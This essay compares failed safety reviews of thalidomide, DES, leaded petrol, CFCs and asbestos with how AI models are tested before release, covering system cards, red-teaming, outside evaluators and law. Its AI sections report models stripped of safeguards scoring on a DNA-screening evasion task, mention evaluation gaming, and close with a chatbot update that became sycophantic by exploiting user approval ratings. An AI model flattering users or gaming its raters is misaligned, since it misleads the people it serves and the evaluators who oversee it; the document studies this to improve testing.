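# Products that passed safety review and later did great harm, and what AI evaluators can learn from them

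## What passing review meant for the five products, and how AI models are tested now

In a safety review, examiners judge whether people can use a product without unacceptable harm. Thalidomide, diethylstilbestrol (DES), leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and asbestos all underwent some form of safety review, sold widely, and turned out to do great harm. Companies that build AI models now run their own safety tests before each release, and anyone who designs or judges those tests has reason to ask how the older reviews went wrong. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of comparison and notes that the testing regimes for medicines, cars and aircraft grew out of crises in those industries.

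The five products had little in common. DES is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed for menopausal symptoms and later to prevent miscarriage. Thalidomide was a sedative that some doctors also recommended for morning sickness. Tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol, stopped engines from knocking. CFCs replaced toxic or flammable gases in refrigerators and later propelled aerosol sprays. Asbestos, a fibrous mineral, insulated and fireproofed buildings, ships and machinery.

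### Who examined them, and what the verdict was worth

Of the five products, only DES passed a regulator in the ordinary sense, though people often say all five did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1941 for menopausal symptoms and a few other conditions. The Institute of Medicine's *DES Case Study* (1994) dates the approval for preventing miscarriage to 1947, two years after doctors had begun to prescribe it for that purpose. In 1951 the FDA concluded that DES was safe in pregnancy and stopped requiring manufacturers to file an application before selling it for that use. Twenty years later, doctors linked a rare cancer in young women to their mothers' use of the drug, and the FDA banned its use against miscarriage. By then an estimated 1.5 million babies had been exposed.

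Even this approval meant less than approval does now. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* explains that before 1962, American law required a manufacturer to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked, and an application took effect by default if the FDA did not object in time. Controlled trials in the 1950s found that DES did not prevent miscarriage, but doctors kept prescribing it for that purpose until 1971.

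Thalidomide went through no official safety trial in West Germany, where Chemie Grünenthal launched it in 1957 as Contergan. The usual summary, given in the *History* by Germany's drug regulator, BfArM, is that medicines at that time only had to be registered. But Voit's *Rechtsgutachten Staatshaftungsfragen Duogynon*, a legal opinion for the German health ministry about another drug of the period, shows that the federal duty to register began only in October 1961, weeks before thalidomide left the market. A wartime decree of 1943 banned the manufacture of new medicines without an exemption until the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in January 1959. A company launching a drug in 1957 therefore needed an official permit, though this was not a safety trial.

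Even after registration began, according to Voit, officials did not check a drug's safety before registering it, and later news of harmful effects gave them no grounds to remove it from the register. West Germany did not start licensing medicines on proof of quality, efficacy and safety until 1978.

The evidence supporting thalidomide in 1957 came mostly from its maker. *The History of Thalidomide* describes experiments on mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits, and a clinical report on 300 patients with no comparison group. Nobody gave the drug to pregnant animals before people began taking it. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that it damaged about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide.

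The United States never approved thalidomide in those years. The company Richardson-Merrell applied in 1960, and the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data until the news of birth defects arrived from Europe. Her refusal to sign prevented a much larger disaster, but it did not keep the drug away from Americans. Richardson-Merrell had meanwhile handed out more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors as part of clinical trials that the law barely regulated. About 20,000 patients took them, and at least 207 of those patients were pregnant. (The FDA did allow thalidomide on the market in 1998, for a complication of leprosy and under strict controls on pregnancy.)

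Leaded petrol had been on sale for two years when the US Surgeon General appointed seven scientists to examine it, after workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for prohibiting the fuel, as long as regulations controlled its distribution and use. Neither the committee nor the Surgeon General had the power to ban it.

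CFCs owed their reputation for safety to two testers. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation with roots in the insurance industry, graded refrigerant gases for fire risk and toxicity, and the US Bureau of Mines exposed animals to them. Both correctly judged the danger of a leak in a room. Companies did not need a licence to sell CFCs, but the results reassured insurers and buyers.

No one reviewed asbestos before it went on sale. Industry had used it for half a century by the time a British government study of factory workers in 1930 led to rules on dust. In 1938, the US Public Health Service proposed a numerical dust limit. Both measures dealt with asbestosis, the lung scarring that inspectors could already see. They applied to workplaces and left asbestos on the market.

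| Product | What reviewers examined | Reviewer | Verdict | First sale | Harm established | Use ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Safety for menopausal symptoms, then in pregnancy | FDA | Approval in 1941 and 1947; "safe in pregnancy" in 1951 | 1941 (US) | 1971 | 1971 (US, against miscarriage) |
| Thalidomide | Sedation and poisoning in small animals; sedation in 300 patients | Mainly the maker; the FDA for the US | Maker: non-toxic. FDA: no approval at the time | 1956 in a flu remedy, 1957 as Contergan | 1961 | 1961 (West Germany, UK); restricted US sale from 1998 |
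| Leaded petrol | Signs of lead in drivers and garage workers | Committee of the US Surgeon General | No good grounds for a ban (1926) | 1923 | 1970s, for children at everyday exposure | 1996 (US road vehicles); 2021 (last country) |
| CFCs | Flammability; poisoning of animals by inhalation | Underwriters Laboratories; US Bureau of Mines | Non-flammable, very low toxicity | About 1931 | Predicted 1974; ozone loss measured 1985 | Production largely over by 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere |
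| Asbestos | Nothing before sale; later, lung disease in workers | British and US health officials | Dust controls (1931, 1938) | 1870s, on an industrial scale | Asbestosis 1930; lung cancer 1955; mesothelioma 1960 | UK ban 1999, EU 2005; some countries still use it |

The dates for harm are partly a matter of judgement, because they mark when published evidence became hard to dispute. In several cases someone had given a warning long before. The delays varied widely. Thalidomide's effects came to light within about four years of its launch because the damage was visible at birth, but CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years before two chemists worked out what the gases might do to the ozone layer.

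### Four ways a review can fail

Two terms help describe what went wrong. An endpoint is a specific outcome that a test is designed to detect, such as death within ten days or a birth defect. Exposure is how much of a product reaches someone, for how long and by what route. For AI, it is the amount and kind of use.

The first mechanism of failure is the untested endpoint, a harm that the review could not have detected because no one had designed a test for it, as with thalidomide and birth defects. Population shift is a difference between the people, doses or conditions tested and those in real use. The 1926 committee studied working men, but children later breathed the exhaust too. Long latency means that harm takes longer to appear after first exposure than the review lasts, so DES could look safe in 1951 and cause cancer in teenagers two decades later. Captured testing is testing in which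 the party that profits from a favourable result controls the design, funding, data or publication. Historians bring this charge against the asbestos and lead industries in particular.

These mechanisms overlap. The cancer in the daughters of DES patients appeared late, and no one had tested for it. A longer trial would have done little to reveal it if doctors had examined only the mothers. Distinguishing the mechanisms is still useful because each needs a different fix. Because these five products were chosen for having failed, they can't be used to estimate how often reviews fail.

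### How developers test an AI model before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's abilities and behaviour before users get the model. The developer runs it, or an outside group does with the developer's permission. Weidinger and colleagues observe that the same input to a generative AI system can produce different outputs, and that developers build these systems to be open-ended, which makes it hard to decide what to measure. Drug trials mostly avoid this second problem because a drug application names the condition the drug treats.

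Capability tests measure what a model can do when as little as possible holds it back, so testers ask for versions without the protections that ordinary users meet. For example, SecureBio, an independent group that assesses the risk of biological misuse, tested several variants of OpenAI's flagship model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one variant, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous biology. Another variant, which OpenAI did not release, also lacked the model's own trained refusals.

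On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work, the version without classifiers scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio also gave the model long tasks to complete by itself over many steps. In one, it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers. In another, it had to evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders, and the version without safeguards scored 69.8% on that task. The question-and-answer scores exclude anything the model refused to answer, and are closer to an upper limit on the model's knowledge than to an estimate of the help a member of the public would get.

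Cybersecurity has its own sets of tests. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported results on tests including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. It judged that Mythos 5.1 and the related Fable 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released.

Behavioural tests examine what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model respects restrictions and warnings, whether it misleads users about coding work or a broken search tool, and how it behaves in realistic work settings. It also has a section on models that game the evaluation. Other behavioural tests check ordinary conduct, such as how a model answers young users or people in distress.

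Such results are usually mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model's safety had improved on biological weapons but worsened on surveillance and influence operations. When it worked as an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped with legitimate security work more often than the others. Anthropic weighed these results and released the model with safeguards in place.

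In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to break a model's protections. They may use jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get round the model's refusals, or prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes both fixed sets of jailbreaks and attacks that take several turns of conversation. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5, but it temporarily chose a wider safety margin for its cyber safeguards while it worked on reducing false positives.

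The developer then compares the evidence with thresholds that it wrote itself. OpenAI calls its scheme the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra explained that a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released it, so a model can cross a threshold and still go on sale. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November with the same cybersecurity rating and a rating of "High" for both biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement.

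Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) from the ability to help make new ones (CB-2). Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 in CB-1, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had kept that model out of CB-2. Anthropic relied on expert judgement and comparison with an earlier model rather than a pass mark, so the soundness of the decision depends on how well it had judged the earlier model.

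The system that passes or fails a test is also more than the model, so anyone reading a result needs to know which configuration produced it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

### System cards and outside evaluators

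In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day it released the model. The card has sections on training data, dangerous capabilities, safeguards, threat modelling (analysing how someone might misuse the system) and internal deployment (use of a model by the company's own staff). As in thalidomide's American trials, people can be exposed to a product before its public release.

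Cards are public, whereas Grünenthal's customers had no comparable document, and outsiders do dispute them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed Anthropic's November card section by section and objected sharply to its treatment of one threat from autonomous AI. But the developer writes the card, and a critic without access to the model or the underlying data can mostly check only whether the argument is coherent.

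Some AI developers involve outside evaluators. Anthropic's November card includes findings from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI brought in the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models.

SecureBio's account of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that such access can help outsiders find a real defect before a model is released. The group received the model on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the classifiers switched off, an early version had refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade DNA screening, while earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every one. The classifiers had blocked these requests throughout in the versions with full production safeguards, so OpenAI was repairing a second layer of defence. SecureBio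 received the revised launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

The whole exchange took 22 days, which is long enough to find a request the model should refuse but doesn't, and far too short to observe anything that develops over months of use. SecureBio kept control of its own methods, but no general rule guarantees evaluators that control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

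### Which parts the law requires

Legally, releasing an AI model in 2026 is more like launching CFCs than launching a modern drug. Specialists assess the product, and the seller decides whether the results are good enough. Neither the EU nor the US has a statute requiring developers to wait for an official finding of safety before releasing a general-purpose model.

The EU comes closer to requiring the tests themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to evaluate them under standardised protocols. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, the legal term for red-teaming. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The provider carries out the evaluation, but the European Commission can demand the documentation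 and, if that is insufficient, evaluate the model itself.

No US federal statute requires developers to test AI models for safety before release. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their test results to the government, but that duty ended in 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The summary must state how far outside evaluators took part, but the Act doesn't require developers to involve any.

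## Choosing which harms to test for: thalidomide and CFCs

Scientists tested both thalidomide and CFCs on animals before many people were exposed to them, and found very little sign of poisoning. Poisoning was a sensible thing to look for, because the sleeping pills of the 1950s could kill in overdose and the refrigerants of the 1920s could kill if they leaked. But thalidomide did its worst damage to embryos and CFCs did theirs to the ozone layer, and neither set of tests covered those harms. Grünenthal could have tested for harm to embryos with existing methods, but it is hard to see how anyone in 1930 could have designed a test for damage to the ozone layer.

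### What the mouse tests of thalidomide measured

A lethal-dose test estimates how much of a substance kills an animal. Experimenters give each of several groups of animals a different dose, count the deaths and calculate the dose that would kill half the animals in a group. Toxicologists call this dose the LD50 and express it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg).

Grünenthal's scientists published their results in 1956, alongside results for other sedatives. The table shows some of the figures, as reproduced by Ruthenberg (2016) in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*. The last column is the lethal dose divided by the sedative dose.

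| Drug | Smallest sedative dose in mice (mg/kg) | LD50 in mice (mg/kg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenobarbital (Luminal) | 40 | 300 | 7.5 |
| Glutethimide (Doriden) | 75 | 600 | 8 |
| Methylpentynol | 150 | 750 | 5 |
| Sodium bromide | 500 | 8,000 | 16 |
| Thalidomide | 100 | More than 5,000 | More than 50 |

Eight times the sedative dose of Doriden killed half the mice, while fifty times the sedative dose of thalidomide killed none. This was a real advantage for doctors who worried about suicide and accidental overdose, and Grünenthal's scientists presented it as one. The mistake was to conclude that thalidomide was "non-toxic" because a single huge dose did not kill mice, and then to advertise it as "completely harmless".

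The evidence that the drug caused sleep was also indirect. The scientists hung a cage of eight mice on a spring, so that each movement dipped a wire into acid and released hydrogen. They counted the mice as asleep when the gas fell to half its usual volume. Ruthenberg points out that eight mice rarely all fall asleep at the same time, so the scientists were treating reduced movement as sleep.

The mice may also have survived because little of the drug reached their blood. Thalidomide barely dissolves in water, so much of each dose may have passed through the gut without being absorbed. Grünenthal's scientists knew about the poor solubility but asserted that the compound was harmless in itself. *The History of Thalidomide* points out that they never measured how much of it entered the blood.

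G. B. Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, which sold thalidomide in Britain, got similar results in mice. But when he published them in 1960, he warned that the lack of toxicity might be "due to a limited absorption". Some months after his first experiments, he tried finely ground thalidomide suspended in sugar solution, similar to a syrup that Grünenthal had just begun to sell as safe for children, and found that it was highly toxic to mice.

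So the test was misleading even about poisoning. AI evaluators face a similar ambiguity when a model scores badly on a test of dangerous abilities, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out.

Grünenthal also gave mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits daily doses of 100 to 500 mg/kg for 30 days, and the animals seemed to tolerate them. A month was probably too short to reveal the drug's other serious effect, lasting nerve damage in the hands and feet. The first four patients with this damage described in a medical journal had taken thalidomide for 18 months to two years.

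### Would a test in pregnant animals have caught the harm?

Thalidomide's suppliers later defended not testing it in pregnant animals by arguing that companies did not normally run such tests at the time. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, reports Grünenthal's position that it had met the standards of the day, and considers it unclear whether the disaster could have been prevented.

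Scientists already had methods for detecting teratogens, which are agents that cause malformations in an embryo. They had been studying malformations in animals since the 1930s. In some of the first experiments, described in *Teratogens*, sows that lacked vitamin A during pregnancy gave birth to piglets without eyes. Roelcke (2022) notes in *The animal model of human disease* that by the time of thalidomide, researchers had shown that many compounds could cause malformations in the young of laboratory animals.

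At least one maker of sedatives had tested for birth defects. In 1954, two years before Grünenthal's paper, F. M. Berger described tests in which he fed rats meprobamate for 15 months, mated them in the twelfth week and examined the newborns for defects. This example undermines the claim that nobody ran such tests, though it does not show that they were routine.

Doctors had also heard warnings about drugs in pregnancy. In *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored*, Anderson (2016) traces them to Ballantyne, an Edinburgh lecturer, in 1904, but doubts that heeding them would have entirely prevented the thalidomide disaster.

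The companies also had reason to run the test because they expected pregnant women to take the drug. Richardson-Merrell's application to the FDA proposed thalidomide for insomnia in pregnancy but offered no data on whether that was safe. A paper on pregnant patients appeared in 1961 under the name of Ray Nulsen, an Ohio obstetrician. Ruthenberg reports that the company's medical director wrote it and that it dealt particularly with the last three months of pregnancy.

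The Society of Toxicology's *The Tragedy of Birth Defects* (2018) places most of thalidomide's damage between days 20 and 36 after fertilisation, when as little as 50 mg can cause defects in up to half of pregnancies. A study of late pregnancy therefore had almost no chance of detecting the harm.

It is harder to say what an animal test would have shown. After thalidomide was withdrawn, Somers gave pregnant rabbits 150 mg/kg, and in April 1962 he reported offspring with shortened front legs, much like the damage in children. Rats and mice seldom had offspring with such limbs. Roelcke reports that cats and chickens also mostly lacked the typical defects, and that only some strains of rabbits, hamsters and monkeys were affected.

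Researchers at the Chester Beatty Research Institute injected female mice with thalidomide every day from before mating until they gave birth. *Tumour-incidence in progeny of thalidomide-treated mice* reports only one malformed mouse, and it was the father that had received the drug. The researchers attributed the lack of malformations to mice being insensitive to the drug, but acknowledged that injecting it under the skin might be less effective than feeding it to them. Somers had observed that injected thalidomide tends to stay at the injection site.

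Negative results like these could mislead experts. In April 1962, Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, still doubted that thalidomide caused the malformations. One of his reasons, according to Kim and Scialli's *Thalidomide* (2011), was the failure to produce them in rats.

Shanks, Greek and Greek (2009), in *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, argue that animal tests could not have predicted thalidomide's harm. They compare choosing a species to betting on a horse race, because some animal will turn out to match humans but nobody knows which one until the human results are in. They add that the animals with limb defects had received 25 to 150 times the human dose. Almost any drug can cause birth defects in some species at some dose, so a positive result is weak evidence unless safe drugs usually test negative.

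*The History of Thalidomide* answers several of these points. Rat embryos often died and dissolved in the womb instead of surviving with short limbs. About 20 papers in the two years after the withdrawal reported smaller litters and signs of these deaths. Some of the negative results came from poor technique. Rats eat deformed pups soon after birth, and experimenters who stained the skeletons found twice as many defects as those who didn't. Thalidomide also breaks down quickly in water that isn't acidic enough, so some animals probably received little of the active drug.

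The doses were also less extreme than they looked. At 150 mg/kg, the peak thalidomide level in a rabbit's blood was only three times that in a person taking a normal dose, and Somers later produced the same malformations with 30 mg/kg.

Both sides have a cause to defend. Shanks and colleagues oppose using animals to predict human reactions, while *The History of Thalidomide* openly defends animal research. But they are partly answering different questions. Probably no test of the period could have predicted that thalidomide would shorten children's arms. However, a sign that a sleeping pill might harm embryos was all a company needed to withhold it from pregnant women.

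Whether a test in pregnant animals would have revealed the danger depended heavily on the choice of animal. In its 30-day study, Grünenthal had already given rabbits doses in the range that later caused malformations. The same doses would probably have revealed the danger in pregnant rabbits of a sensitive strain. But rats were the more obvious choice, since Berger had used them, and a rat study might have found nothing more alarming than small litters. Grünenthal could then have advertised the drug as tested in pregnancy.

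### The tests that became standard

Britain set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs in 1963. Its toxicity experts expected companies to follow, at a minimum, recommendations written for the British drug industry, which called for tests in rabbits and in either mice or rats. Experimenters were to give three doses throughout pregnancy, the highest being the most the mother could tolerate. On the day before birth, they would open the uterus and count the living, dead and malformed young, as well as the embryos that had dissolved. In a second study, they would follow the offspring until weaning and stain the skeletons. This procedure avoided several of the errors that had hidden thalidomide's effects in rats.

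In the United States, the FDA laid the foundation in 1966 for three studies. Segment I covered fertility and general reproduction, segment II malformations, and segment III the period around birth. Kim and Scialli say that toxicologists had previously tended to test particular hypotheses, whereas the new studies applied the same systematic search to every drug, whether or not the company suspected it of harming embryos.

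Regulators still use this basic design. The FDA's *S5(R3) Detection of Reproductive and Developmental Toxicity for Human Pharmaceuticals* (2021) is the third revision of an international guideline that grew out of the thalidomide case. American chemical-testing rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, also require testing in at least two mammalian species.

Kim and Scialli find it unclear whether the two-species rule has improved testing by adding a second species, usually the rabbit. They mention a suggestion that a more thorough study of one species might be better. Ruthenberg objects that regulators chose the rabbit because it reacts to thalidomide, and that nobody can know in advance whether it will react to the next teratogen.

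*Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers extrapolate drug doses from animals to people, recommends choosing test species according to how a drug works in the body. Thalidomide binds to a protein called cereblon, and differences in that protein explain much of the variation in how species respond to the drug. The advice is good when the mechanism is known, but researchers identified thalidomide's link to cereblon only in 2010. Testers of a new drug may have little except convention to guide their choice of species.

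Mary Seller, a clinical scientist at Guy's Hospital in London, drew a more cautious conclusion in 1962. She considered tests in pregnant animals essential, but warned that a negative result might not show that a drug was safe for people. She advised against giving pregnant women drugs with unknown effects unless their lives depended on it.

### How CFC-12 earned the top grade

CFC-12, or dichlorodifluoromethane, became one of the most widely used refrigerants. Its competitors around 1930 included ammonia and sulphur dioxide, both toxic, so the obvious question was what would happen if CFC-12 leaked.

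Underwriters Laboratories designed its test around the people most likely to breathe leaked gas, such as householders, repairmen and firefighters. For each concentration of gas, the testers put 12 guinea pigs in a chamber. They removed three after 5 minutes, three after 30, three after 60 and the last three after 120, if the animals had survived that long. Over the next two to ten days they observed the animals or examined their organs for damage.

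The gases then received grades from class 1, the most dangerous, to class 6, the safest. Sulphur dioxide was in class 1 because it killed or seriously injured guinea pigs within five minutes at concentrations of 0.5 to 1%. Ammonia did so within 30 minutes and was in class 2. CFC-12 was in class 6 because two hours at 20% caused no injury. Carbon dioxide ranked as slightly less safe than CFC-12.

A finding of "no injury" could still include temporary effects. Garcia's review for NASA, *Dichlorodifluoromethane (Freon 12)*, describes the effects recorded in the laboratory's 1933 report. Guinea pigs showed none after two hours at a concentration of 5.1%, but at 19.3% they retched slightly within half an hour and trembled with longer exposure. At around 30% they could not stand. All of them recovered within a day.

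This was a good test for its purpose. It used realistic exposures and followed the animals afterwards. The laboratory had tested existing refrigerants the same way, so buyers could compare the new gas with them. Later research largely supported its low toxicity grade. Rats and mice that breathed air containing 0.5% of the gas for four hours a day over many months developed no cancers that researchers could attribute to it.

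The US Bureau of Mines had begun its own study earlier. In May 1930, Sayers, Yant and colleagues reported enough results in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane* to indicate how toxic the gas was and how hazardous it would be to health as a refrigerant. They were still working out which combinations of exposure time and concentration killed animals, and studying how people responded to concentrations within the safe range. The gas had already been selected for commercial use, based on the Bureau's early results and a preliminary investigation at another laboratory.

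The Bureau's scientists thanked Thomas Midgley of the refrigerator company Frigidaire, who had earlier developed leaded petrol, for suggesting the investigation, arranging the company's cooperation and advising them during the experiments. A firm with plans for the gas had therefore helped to shape the test. The acknowledgement mentions Frigidaire's cooperation but no sum of money, so it does not settle who paid.

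The guinea pig test also missed a danger to people. The body releases adrenaline under stress, and CFC-12 can make the heart respond to it with a dangerously irregular beat. Garcia reports that this happened in dogs that received adrenaline while breathing the gas at a concentration of 0.5%, far below the level that guinea pigs had survived. In a 1943 experiment, a volunteer who breathed it at 11% developed an irregular heartbeat within ten minutes.

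In the late 1960s, growing numbers of young people inhaled aerosol propellants to get high, and some died suddenly, often just after exertion or a fright. Scientists had known for years that related chemicals affected the heart in a way that could cause such deaths, so testers could have looked for this effect. Garcia also found no studies of whether CFC-12 affected reproduction or development, decades after thalidomide had made such tests standard for drugs.

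### How an inert gas reached the ozone layer

CFC-12 passed its safety tests largely because it is chemically inert, meaning that it hardly reacts with anything. It does not burn, and animals exhale most of the CFC-12 they inhale unchanged, in 20 to 50 minutes according to Garcia. Because the body cannot break it down, it produces few harmful by-products. The same inertness makes it hard to break down in the atmosphere.

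By the early 1970s James Lovelock, a British scientist, had detected a related gas, CFC-11, in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory. The amounts were tiny, and he saw no danger in them. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what eventually happened to these gases. They checked the processes that normally remove pollutants from the lower atmosphere and found that none worked well on CFCs. The gases hardly dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out. They do not react with the chemicals that remove many other pollutants, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere does not break them apart.

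The gases therefore accumulate, and over the years air currents carry some of them up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer lies. High in that layer they meet short-wave ultraviolet light that the ozone below would otherwise absorb. This light has enough energy to break a chlorine atom off the molecule:

CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl

The free chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen:

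Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The chlorine monoxide then meets a single oxygen atom, which sunlight produces at that height, and releases the chlorine:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine can then destroy another ozone molecule. It acts as a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, so small amounts of CFCs can do a lot of damage. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. As ozone thins, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer reaches the ground.

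Molina and Rowland published this argument in *Nature* in June 1974. They based it on Lovelock's measurements, production figures, laboratory data on how CFCs absorb light, known reaction rates and estimates of how air mixes between the layers of the atmosphere. They had not observed any ozone loss. Other scientists had recently described the same chlorine cycle but had considered different sources of chlorine. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs could remain in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years and might reach 10 to 30 times their level at the time, so the damage would continue long after production stopped.

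No improvement to the guinea pig test would have revealed the damage to the ozone layer. The animals breathed the gas at more than a billion times its 1974 concentration in the open air, and it did them no lasting harm. The damage to the ozone layer depended on the total amount released worldwide, and the test looked only at the gas's effects on the animals.

### Omitted and unconceived endpoints

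Birth defects were an omitted endpoint in the testing of thalidomide. People already knew about this kind of harm and how to test for it, but nobody ran the test. Ozone loss was an unconceived endpoint in 1930, because nobody had yet thought that a refrigerant could cause it. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of how the ozone layer forms that year. Scientists did not begin to work out how traces of other substances could destroy ozone in repeating cycles until about 1950.

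Ruthenberg rejects this contrast. He calls thalidomide's effect on embryos a new and unpredictable property, and compares it with the effect of CFCs on ozone. In his view, nobody asked for tests in pregnant animals or would have known which animal to use. He is right that chemists could not have worked out the effect from the drug's structure, and the later disputes over rats and rabbits support his point about species. But a tester doesn't have to predict a result to look for it. Berger examined newborn rats in his tests of meprobamate even though he had no particular reason to think the drug would deform them.

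Evaluators can look for harms their tests omit by listing the people likely to use the product, including those the seller would rather not discuss, and what could happen to them. They can also check what testers of similar products look for. They should publish the harms they did not test for, with reasons. If Grünenthal had been obliged to print "not tested in pregnancy" beside its claim that thalidomide was harmless, doctors would at least have known the limits of that claim.

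The evaluator also needs to know whether the test can detect the harm. Toxicologists check this with a positive control, a substance already known to cause the effect, and some now use thalidomide to judge new methods. For an AI test, the positive control would be a model known to have the fault. If that model passes the test, a good score for any other model means very little. But a positive control shows only that the test can detect one known form of the harm, and the next product may cause a different one.

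Evaluators can't list a harm nobody has thought of, but they can ask broader questions that don't depend on knowing the harm. For CFCs, a useful question would have been where all the gas would end up. A chemist in 1930 could have reasoned that if nothing destroys a gas, it must accumulate somewhere. This would not have revealed the threat to ozone, but it would have been a reason to measure the gas in the air as production grew. Underwriters Laboratories and the Bureau of Mines were both studying leaks, so neither had the job of thinking about total production. Similarly, an evaluator who tests an AI model one conversation at a time can miss effects that arise only from very large numbers of conversations.

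It also helps to examine closely the property that makes a product seem safe, such as the stability of CFCs, and to involve people from other fields. Molina and Rowland, who were not toxicologists, were tracking CFCs through the atmosphere, which no safety tester had been asked to do. Even with these steps, testers may miss a harm. Ruthenberg observes that the only way to remove the risk from new substances is to stop making them. For refrigerants, that would have left people with ammonia and sulphur dioxide in their kitchens. But the case for introducing a product slowly and watching for surprises is stronger when it will spread widely and nobody can recall it.

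Whether a harm was unconceived or omitted also depends on the date. Nobody had conceived of ozone loss in 1930, but after June 1974 a company that introduced a new chlorine-containing propellant without considering the ozone layer was omitting a known harm. Safety reviewers therefore need to revise their list of endpoints whenever someone discovers a new way for a product to do damage, and to retest products that passed under the old list.

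## Harms that were missing from the tests when chatbots were released

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Some of OpenAI's testers had been uneasy about the update, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI's two published accounts are detailed enough to judge whether sycophancy was an omitted endpoint, like birth defects in the testing of thalidomide, or an unconceived one, like ozone loss.

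### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

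According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes involving the model's memory of its users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding their approval probably made the model more sycophantic.

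OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, attributes the mistake to relying too much on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general danger that a model can learn to exploit its raters' quirks, giving answers that only look better.

Before release, the update went through four kinds of test.

| Test | What OpenAI looked for | Result for the April update |
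|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of questions | Ability in maths, coding and chat; personality; general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on use by in-house experts | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's stated principles | Some testers found its behaviour slightly "off" |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
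| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was misleading about sycophancy, because people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, which could raise a sycophantic model's score. A survey of thalidomide's first patients would have had a similar weakness, since many of them slept well and would probably have rated the drug highly.

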